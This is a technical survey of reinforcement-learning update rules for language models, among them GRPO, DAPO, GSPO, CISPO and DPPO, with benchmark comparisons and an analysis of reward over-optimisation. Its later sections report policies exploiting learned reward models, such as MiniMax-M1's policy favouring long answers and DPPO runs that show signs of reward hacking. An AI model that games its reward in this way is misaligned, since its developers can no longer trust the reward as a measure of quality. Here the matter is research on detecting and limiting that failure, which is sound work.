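Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report in *DAPO* (2025) that Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, scored 30% on AIME 2024 after they trained it with plain GRPO. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American maths competition. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. During the GRPO run, the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are, fell quickly. Some groups then contained nearly identical responses, which left little to compare.

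DAPO attributes part of this to the upper clipping limit. With a clip of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 is no longer pushed up once its probability passes 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. In DAPO's run, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

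DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. In the three-response example, C's limit rises only from 0.06 to 0.064, but the difference adds up over many batches. A token whose probability rose to its limit in every batch would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

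The full DAPO system combines Clip-Higher with several other changes. The researchers trained on 17,000 maths prompts with checkable whole-number answers and left out the KL penalty because long reasoning takes a policy far from its starting point anyway. They added the techniques one after another and averaged the accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
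|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Clip-Higher added two points, or about half a problem out of 30. The stronger evidence for it is that entropy stayed higher once the limit was raised. The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, which keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only ones with both right and wrong answers. This changes the data but not the update rule. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training for writing tasks without checkable answers, also treats dynamic sampling as DAPO's main improvement. The order in which the techniques were added may affect the size of each gain, so the table is only a rough guide to each technique's contribution.

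GRPO averages within each response first, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Long, repetitive wrong answers therefore get only a weak push down per token. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. This added only one point, but the researchers found that it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

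### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Clip-Higher still applies to each token separately. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse of large GRPO runs to the token ratios. (This Zheng, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, is not the Zheng of the PPO-max study.) After a collapse, they could not rescue the run even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping range.

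Their proposal starts from the fact that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the ratio should too. The obvious choice is the response's own probability ratio, but this is the product of its token ratios and depends heavily on length. The earlier example of 500 tokens, each 1% more likely, gave a product of about 145, and 1,000 such tokens would give about 21,000. GSPO therefore takes the geometric mean:

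$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

This is 1.01 in both cases. GSPO then replaces GRPO's token ratio with $s_i$, so its objective averages $\min(s_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i)\hat A_i)$ over the group. If $s_i$ leaves the clipping interval in the direction the advantage favours, every token in the response loses its gradient. Otherwise they all get the same weight.

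The clipping interval has to be tiny because averaging over many tokens keeps $s_i$ close to 1. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. For a 500-token response, this corresponds to a probability ratio for the whole response of between 0.86 and 1.22, which is about as strict as applying PPO's usual clip to that ratio. For a 10,000-token response, the range is 0.05 to 55. Length normalisation keeps the average change per token comparable across lengths, but it allows the total probability of a long response to change much more.

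The theoretical argument for GSPO is weaker than the practical one. Zheng and colleagues call GRPO's objective ill-posed because each token ratio uses a single sample from that token's distribution. A single sample makes the estimate noisy but not biased, and a batch contains many tokens. TRPO's surrogate, which has an improvement bound, weights single actions in the same way. GSPO's $s_i$ is not a correct importance weight either. The response in the example would need a weight of 145 to correct exactly for the change of policy, and GSPO gives it 1.01 before clipping.

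An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the weights hardly matter. It compared GSPO with a version that keeps the clipping but drops the weights, using checkable maths problems and the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The learning curves mostly overlapped, as one would expect if the weights are all close to 1, so GSPO's success probably comes from which responses its clipping leaves out.

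In their own main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of the same base model with checkable rewards and four gradient steps per batch. The baseline was GRPO with a tuned clipping range of 0.8 to 1.27. GSPO trained stably throughout and scored higher than GRPO with the same compute on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. The size of the gain is hard to judge because they published these results as curves, without a table of final scores. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster.

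The stability problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks (experts). In one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single gradient step changes about 10% of the experts that process the same response, so token ratios can jump for reasons that have little to do with learning. To train properly, GRPO needed Routing Replay, which records the experts the sampling policy used and makes the new policy use them again. This takes extra memory and communication. GSPO trained without it, since jumps at individual tokens tend to average out over a long response.

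They average out better in longer responses. In a 500-token response, $s_i$ reaches the upper limit if a single token becomes 22% more likely and nothing else changes, and all 500 tokens then lose their gradient. In a 10,000-token response, a single token would have to become 55 times as likely to have the same effect. The method therefore suits long reasoning much better than the short answers typical of early RLHF.

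*HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO is too coarse because it treats an entire reasoning trace as a single unit, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO's tight limits may slow learning. As a point about credit assignment, *HISPO*'s objection also applies to GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO's token ratios correct for changes in the policy but don't indicate which step was right. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, for cases where advantages differ between tokens.

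### CISPO: capping the weight and keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a different problem with token clipping. When the company MiniMax applied GRPO to its mixture-of-experts model, long reasoning failed to develop. The paper attributes this to the clipping of words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", at which a line of reasoning can change direction. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios rose sharply after the first gradient step and clipping removed them from the remaining steps on that batch. MiniMax took 16 steps per batch, so it lost most of the updates for these tokens. It also tried DAPO's higher clipping limit and found it less effective in this setting.

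CISPO removes the rule that switches a token's gradient off. It caps the weight on the gradient instead, so that token $t$ of response $i$ contributes

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,c)\;\hat A_i\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

where $c$ is the cap and the optimiser treats the weight as a constant. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has gone from 0.01 to 0.04, and the cap is 3. PPO, GRPO and DAPO would give it no further push. CISPO pushes it up with a weight of 3, where the uncapped formula would use 4. The capped gradient is slightly biased, but no single token can dominate the batch through its ratio. MiniMax set no lower limit, so when training pushes a token down, the weight shrinks along with the token's probability.

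In the three-response example, five gradient steps with PPO's clip took the policy to (0.55, 0.38, 0.06), where it stopped. Five CISPO steps of the same size, with a cap of 3, take it to (0.44, 0.48, 0.08). The expected reward is 0.32 instead of 0.255, and the policy is still moving. Moving further is better when the calculation is exact but riskier with sampled batches. Unlike PPO, CISPO has no point at which clipping removes the incentive to keep moving, so the trainer has to limit the movement through the learning rate and the number of steps.

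MiniMax tested CISPO separately from its own architecture by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's maths data with checkable rewards. On AIME 2024, CISPO beat GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps and matched DAPO's score in half the steps. MiniMax then used CISPO to train the 456-billion-parameter M1 model in a three-week run on 512 GPUs.

That run became unstable as MiniMax raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and the later parts of responses degenerated into garbled text. Wrong answers were growing longer much faster than right ones, and because every token had equal weight, the updates lowering their probability accumulated near the end of responses. DAPO had introduced this equal weighting to discourage long bad answers, but here its effect was too strong. To correct this, MiniMax partly returned to averaging within responses, cut off repetitive answers early, and lowered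 both the cap $c$ and the limit on the overall gradient.

### The rules under the same settings

Each of these papers favours its own method, so a comparison by outsiders is useful. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on DAPO's maths prompts with checkable rewards and changed only the update rule. They took eight gradient steps per batch, used no KL penalty, and reported each rule's best checkpoint:

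| Rule | Limits | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | token ratio 0.8 to 1.28 | 45.6% | 34.8% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| GSPO | response ratio 0.997 to 1.005 | 50.3% | 35.5% | 44.6% | 43.5% |
| CISPO | token weight at most 3 | 52.7% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 47.4% |

The ranking matches the claims in the GSPO and CISPO papers, but some of the gaps may be unreliable. GSPO and GRPO score almost the same on AIME 2025, and Song and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the test problems themselves, which inflates all the scores. CISPO's lead also shrank. By the end of training, the best of the existing rules, at 45.5%, was DPPO, which limits a divergence instead of a ratio, so CISPO must have lost at least 1.9 points from its peak.

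The results also depend on the settings. Song and colleagues gave GSPO a clipping interval more than ten times as wide as in its original paper, following a later study that tuned it. They used a form of expert replay for every rule, which removes a problem that GSPO was meant to solve. They ran these rules as baselines for their own method, which came first with 50.5%. Lambert cautions that GSPO and CISPO come from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, and that the benefits may be smaller in small academic experiments.

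### Which rules recent open recipes use

Developers of open models use different rules. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and Qwen has called it the "algorithmic cornerstone" of its further work. Two recipes from autumn 2026 also build on GSPO. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, bases its objective on it. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a series of tasks, uses it at every stage because token ratios become too noisy over long interactions. *AgentMath* (2025), a system that solves maths problems with tools, instead keeps GRPO's token ratios, with Clip-Higher and no KL penalty.

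Song and colleagues count NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from 2026, among the large reasoning models trained with GRPO or one of its variants. The recipes all compute advantages within a group and do not use a value model. They differ in whether they clip tokens or responses, and nobody has shown that one choice is better across different models and tasks.

### Learned rewards

The DAPO, GSPO and CISPO experiments all compare the rules on checkable rewards. GRPO's original experiment used a learned reward model, but that model scored maths solutions. The experiment also took only one gradient step per batch, so it didn't test the clip.

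Of these runs, the later part of MiniMax-M1's training is the closest to RLHF. MiniMax gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks, including some, such as creative writing, with no correct answer. For tasks with no correct answer, a reward model compared each response with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. MiniMax had checked the reward model against human preference judgments, but the model still favoured long answers regardless of quality. Checks before training often failed to prevent this, so MiniMax monitored response length during the run and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to exploit the bias. MiniMax used CISPO throughout, so we can't tell from this run whether another update rule would have handled the problem better.

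The arithmetic for rare tokens and long responses does not depend on the source of the reward, but raising the probability of rare tokens quickly is riskier when the reward is learned. A rare token that gains probability under a correct checker has usually helped to produce a right answer, whereas under a learned reward model it may have helped to produce a response that the model scores too highly. Clip-Higher and CISPO would speed up the token's growth in either case. DAPO and CISPO also omit the KL penalty, which was the most dependable protection against exploiting reward model errors in the early PPO experiments with learned rewards.

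## DPPO and related rules: limiting the change in the whole distribution

PPO, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all use a probability ratio to decide when to drop a gradient. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. It proposes divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which instead measures and limits how much probability has moved between tokens.

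### What one token's ratio measures

Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 and another's falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The rare token's ratio is 3, so PPO no longer pushes its probability up, although it has risen by only 0.0002. The common token's ratio is 0.8, at the edge of the usual interval, so PPO still allows the change, although it is 900 times as large.

Total variation distance measures the amount of probability that has moved:

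$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu, \pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\mu(a) - \pi(a)| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big].$$

Here $\rho(a)$ is the ratio $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$. The factor of one half avoids counting the same probability twice, once for the action that loses it and once for the action that gains it. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0.10 for the change from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10).

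The right-hand side expresses the distance as an average over samples, but PPO's test uses only one sample. In the example, half of $|\rho - 1|$ is 0.07 if the sample is A, 0.10 if it is B and 0.50 if it is C. This one-sample estimate is right on average but five times too high for C, the rare response. Language models sample rare tokens fairly often because their vocabularies are large. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues show that the ratio for such tokens fluctuates widely even when the generation and training software use identical weights, so clipping partly responds to numerical noise.

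### DPPO's mask

DPPO handles each sampled token in three steps:

1. It estimates the divergence $D$ between the sampling policy's distribution over the next token and the current policy's.
2. It checks whether the update would push the token's probability further from its original value. This happens when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1.
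3. It drops the token's gradient if the update pushes further away and $D$ is above a threshold $\delta$. Otherwise the token contributes its usual gradient, weighted by its ratio.

Storing the full distribution at every position of a long response would take too much memory, so Qi and colleagues offer two approximations. The binary version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single category, which reduces total variation to $|\mu(y_t) - \pi(y_t)|$, and the trainer already has both probabilities. The top-k version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest. Both can underestimate the true divergence, because opposite changes within a group cancel out, but they can't overestimate it. The two versions performed about equally well in maths experiments, and the main experiments use the binary one.

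Binary DPPO is therefore a form of clipping whose limits depend on the token's probability. The table gives the range within which a token keeps its gradient in both directions:

| Probability when sampled | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | Total variation up to 0.2 | Binary KL up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00013 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.064 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.008 to 0.15 |
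| 0.90 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

Both forms of DPPO let the probabilities of rare tokens change far more than clipping does. Only the KL form is stricter than clipping for the common token. With a total variation threshold of 0.2, DPPO would still allow that token's probability to fall from 0.90 to 0.72.

The three-response example shows the drawback of the binary approximation. PPO's clip stopped the policy at (0.55, 0.38, 0.06). With the full total variation distance and a threshold of 0.2, the same gradient steps stop at (0.50, 0.43, 0.07), where the distance has just passed 0.2. With the binary version, C's term stays active until C's probability reaches 0.25. Small steps then end at about (0.30, 0.45, 0.25), which is 0.40 from the starting point, or twice the threshold. The expected reward is higher, at 0.475 compared with 0.29, but only because the policy has moved well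 past the threshold. As with PPO's clip, the threshold doesn't cap the total movement.

### An improvement bound without discounting

TRPO's bound becomes infinite without discounting. Qi and colleagues prove a finite version for responses of up to $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2.$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $L'_\mu$ the gain predicted from token ratios, $\xi$ the largest reward in absolute value, and $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation distance at any point in any response. The predicted gain is at most $2\xi T D_{\max}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a 500-token response, this limit is 0.002, about a hundredth of the thresholds DPPO uses. A second bound replaces the penalty with $4\xi$ times the average total variation, summed over the response. The predicted gain is at most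 half of that penalty, so this bound can limit how much an update lowers the expected reward but can never guarantee an improvement.

The proof also gives more weight to changes early in a response, because they affect the text that every later token depends on. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore object to DPPO's use of the same threshold at every position. Their rule, CPPO, sets stricter limits for early tokens and limits the average divergence accumulated so far. They report that, with checkable rewards, CPPO had the best average AIME score at every model size they tested.

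### What DPPO's experiments show

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it was capable of solving, so with a stable rule its accuracy should approach 100%. They tracked the average gap between the probabilities that the generation and training software computed for the same tokens. With CISPO, and with a rule that had no limit, this gap grew until performance collapsed. DPPO kept the gap small, and the model reached nearly perfect accuracy.

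Training also collapsed when DPPO measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software, so the limit has to be measured from the distribution that generated the responses. Skipping the recomputation cuts training compute by about a quarter.

To find the cause of the collapses, they took the rule with no limit and dropped only negative-advantage tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates, and dropping them stabilised training. But a token whose probability falls by at least 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO's clip would also drop it. The experiment therefore shows that training needs some limit on large falls, but not that PPO's limit is too loose for common tokens.

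There is better evidence that clipping is too strict for rare tokens. When Qi and colleagues removed GRPO's clipping for tokens with probability below 0.1, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but didn't speed up learning much. Removing only the lower limit made learning fast at first, but entropy then collapsed. Removing both worked best, which suggests that raising only the upper limit, as DAPO does, addresses only part of the problem.

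The main comparison covered five set-ups, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters trained on about 13,000 maths problems with checkable answers. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished higher in all five. CISPO collapsed in one set-up and GRPO in another. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO without expert replay did better than both baselines did with it.

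These AIME results are shown only as curves, without a table of final scores, but DPPO also finished ahead of the other existing rules in Song and colleagues' comparison.

Most of the total variation runs used a threshold of 0.2. PPO's lower limit lets a token lose at most a fifth of its own probability, which is never more than 0.2. In those runs DPPO therefore allowed every fall that PPO allowed, so its advantage can't have come from protecting common tokens against falls. Giving rare tokens more room to change is a likelier explanation.

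### BandPO: clipping limits from a divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, provide a more direct test of the claim about common tokens. They choose a divergence limit and work out the highest and lowest ratio a token could have without breaking it. For a token with probability $p$, the extreme case scales all the other tokens by the same factor, so the limits are the two solutions for $\rho$ of

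$$p\, f(\rho) + (1-p)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-\rho p}{1-p}\right) = \delta,$$

where the function $f$ specifies the divergence. For total variation the solutions are $1 \pm \delta/p$, with the lower one set to zero if it is negative. For the KL divergence they have to be found numerically.

The left-hand side is the same binary divergence that DPPO uses. Binary KL DPPO with a threshold of 0.05 therefore drops exactly the same gradients as BandPO with a KL limit of 0.05, without having to solve the equation. A ratio outside the limits always means that the policy has left the permitted region, but both methods can miss cases where the policy has left it and the ratio is still within the limits.

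Li and colleagues compared BandPO with GRPO and Clip-Higher on four older models, using maths problems with checkable answers. They also tried a relaxed version that gives common tokens as much room as Clip-Higher does. The scores are averages over AMC 2023, another maths competition, and AIME 2024 and 2025, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Relaxed BandPO | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
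| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 47.4% |

The relaxed version scored lower on every model, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This supports stricter limits for common tokens, though the effect is small. The researchers ran each experiment three times but did not report how much the scores varied between runs.

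Training results from the 3-billion-parameter model also supported the objection about rare tokens. With GRPO, the share of clipping that came from tokens with probabilities below 0.2 hitting the upper limit rose to about 60% in the first 50 steps, and entropy fell quickly. BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall but almost no low-probability tokens at the upper limit, and its final entropy was about ten times as high as GRPO's.

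### TROLL: projecting the policy back

PPO, DPPO and BandPO discard a token's gradient once it passes a limit. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace the policy's distribution with the nearest one inside the limit, and keep the gradient. If $\tilde\pi$ is the network's new distribution for a token, TROLL finds the distribution closest to $\tilde\pi$ whose KL divergence from $\mu$ is at most $\epsilon$. The solution is a weighted geometric mixture,

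$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \mu(a)^{\eta/(\eta+1)}\;\tilde\pi(a)^{1/(\eta+1)},$$

where a one-dimensional search finds the $\eta$ that just satisfies the limit. If $\tilde\pi$ is already inside, TROLL leaves it alone.

Suppose training has moved the example policy to (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), and the limit is 0.05. The projection gives about (0.55, 0.38, 0.07). PPO's clip stopped close to this point, but here gradients pass through the projection, so training can still move probability between B and C while staying at the limit.

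TROLL uses the projected distribution only to compute the training objective, so the network's own distribution may still exceed the limit. It therefore adds a penalty that pulls the network's distribution towards the projected one. To reduce computation, TROLL works only with the most likely tokens, five to ten of which usually cover more than 99.99% of the probability.

TROLL scored about 3 to 10 percentage points higher than clipping on DAPO's maths problems, using Qwen models and GRPO. The gain on programming tasks was 7 to 18 points. Becker and colleagues also found improvements with other ways of estimating advantages, and some models trained stably with TROLL where clipping failed completely. All of these experiments used checkable rewards. The results support the claim that clipping is a poor substitute for a KL limit, but TROLL changes both the shape of the limit and the treatment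 of tokens beyond it, so the gains don't show how much each change contributed. TROLL predates DPPO, and neither paper compares them.

### Does DPPO's mask waste useful gradients?

Yao and colleagues accept DPPO's measure of distance but object to its abrupt cut-off. Just below the threshold a token has its full gradient, and just above it has none, so nothing pulls the token back. Their method, DRPO, adapts the quadratic penalty of *Simple Policy Optimization*, which applied it to the ratio. For each token it maximises

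$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t)\,(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

When an update pushes a token away from its original probability, this multiplies the usual gradient by

$$w_t = 1 - \frac{|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, the gradient has half its normal strength after a change of 0.1, is zero at 0.2 and reverses beyond that. When an update moves the probability back towards its original value, the minus sign becomes a plus and the gradient gets stronger.

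The researchers tested DRPO in six maths set-ups with checkable rewards, including two with 8-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap between the generation and training software. DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six, while GRPO often collapsed in the 8-bit runs. Applying the penalty only beyond DPPO's threshold worked about as well as applying it everywhere, which suggests that the benefit comes from pulling back tokens that have passed the threshold.

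The DRPO paper's own tuning experiments weaken the case against the mask. Its main comparison set DPPO's threshold to 0.15 throughout. In the tuning experiments, DPPO with a threshold of 0.6 roughly matched DRPO when both generation and training used 8-bit arithmetic. With standard precision, 0.15 was DPPO's best threshold, and DRPO still did better. A hard mask can therefore do about as well as DRPO in at least one difficult case, although it may need more tuning.

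The published value of DRPO's $\delta$, 12.5, is also a problem. A probability can't change by more than 1, so with this value $w_t$ would never fall below 0.92 and the gradient would never reverse. The number is called a coefficient in an appendix, so it may be the strength of the penalty rather than the threshold. The implemented method worked well, but the stated formula and setting together can't explain why.

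Yao and colleagues also tried several KL penalties towards the sampling policy, and all did worse than DRPO. They attribute this to gradients that still depend on the sampled token's ratio. TROLL computes its KL divergence over nearly the whole distribution, so this result isn't evidence against TROLL.

### Results with a learned reward model

Of these papers, only DPPO's reports runs with a learned reward model. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on open-ended prompts, scored by the Skywork reward model. In both cases, DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. They then tested the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's:

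| Model | Learned reward at step 150 | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

Adjusting for length reduces DPPO's lead over GRPO from 7.7 points to 3.9, because DPPO's answers were longer. The comparison also evaluates both methods at step 150. By step 450, DPPO's learned reward had risen to 70.3 and GRPO's to 45.2, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. GRPO's reward at step 450 was below DPPO's at step 150, so comparing the methods at equal reward, or at equal distance from the starting model, could give a different result.

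DPPO can thus make faster progress on a learned reward, and some of that progress also appears in an independent judge's scores. It doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model, because it measures distance from the sampling policy, which changes with every batch. The evidence for using DPPO in preference-based training is one benchmark result with an automated judge. Neither Qi and colleagues nor He and colleagues, in their experiment with two KL penalties, asked people which answers they preferred.

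## Training with a KL penalty to the starting model and no clipping

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, normally the starting model, gives training a definite endpoint, whereas DPPO leaves a policy free to exploit a learned reward over many batches. In 2024, researchers at Cohere argued that RLHF needs little besides this penalty, and they removed clipping.

### The objective and its optimum

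For a prompt $x$, training with the penalty maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then renormalise:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

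Here $Z$ is the normaliser. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy has an objective value lower than the optimum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Lambert calls this optimum the reward-tilted reference in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

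In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the exponential factors are 1 for A, 1.65 for B and 2.72 for C, and the normaliser is 1.248. The optimal policy therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.561, 0.330 and 0.109. The expected reward rises from 0.175 to 0.274, and the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.052, so the objective is $0.274 - 0.052 = 0.222$.

Further training cannot improve on this policy. The penalised reward, $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is now 0.222 for all three responses, so every advantage is zero and the gradient is zero. Unlike PPO's clipped objective, this one has a single best policy. Always answering C would score −2.00, which is its reward of 1 minus its KL divergence of 3.00.

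The optimum also depends heavily on the starting model. A response that has zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. A rare response can become much more probable, but this may take many gradient steps because the policy seldom samples it.

### Reward over-optimisation

If the rewards in the example were right, $\beta = 1$ would be too strict, since the policy still gives the worst response 56% of the time. Suppose instead that the reward model is wrong about C, and people actually find it as bad as A. The table shows the optimum for several values of $\beta$:

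| $\beta$ | Policy (A, B, C) | KL from the starting model | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.165 |
| 0.38 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 2.79 | 0.98 | 0.016 |

As $\beta$ falls, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

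In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

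They used two methods: PPO, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. According to these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

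Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation across methods.

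Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty towards the starting model. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. At a given divergence, penalised policies scored higher on the proxy but not on the gold model. The penalty made the policy converge sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

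The formula for the optimum helps explain this. Among all policies at the same KL divergence, $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy score, but not necessarily the highest true reward. The penalty's practical advantage is that training converges on its own, whereas early stopping requires someone to notice when the true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested only one size of policy and reward model.

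Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that Gao's PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of preference data affects the peak. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimised against the proxies without training a policy, either by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy's score. The reweighting approximates the optimum above.

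The theory assumes that responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so $K$ should grow with $\log M$. Increasing $M$ by a factor of 500, the range covered in the experiments, would raise $K$ by only about 6.2.

A fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The fits concern the height of the peak, so the advice about the KL divergence depends more on the theory. The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse, because it assumes an ideal proxy whose score equals the expected true reward given the data.

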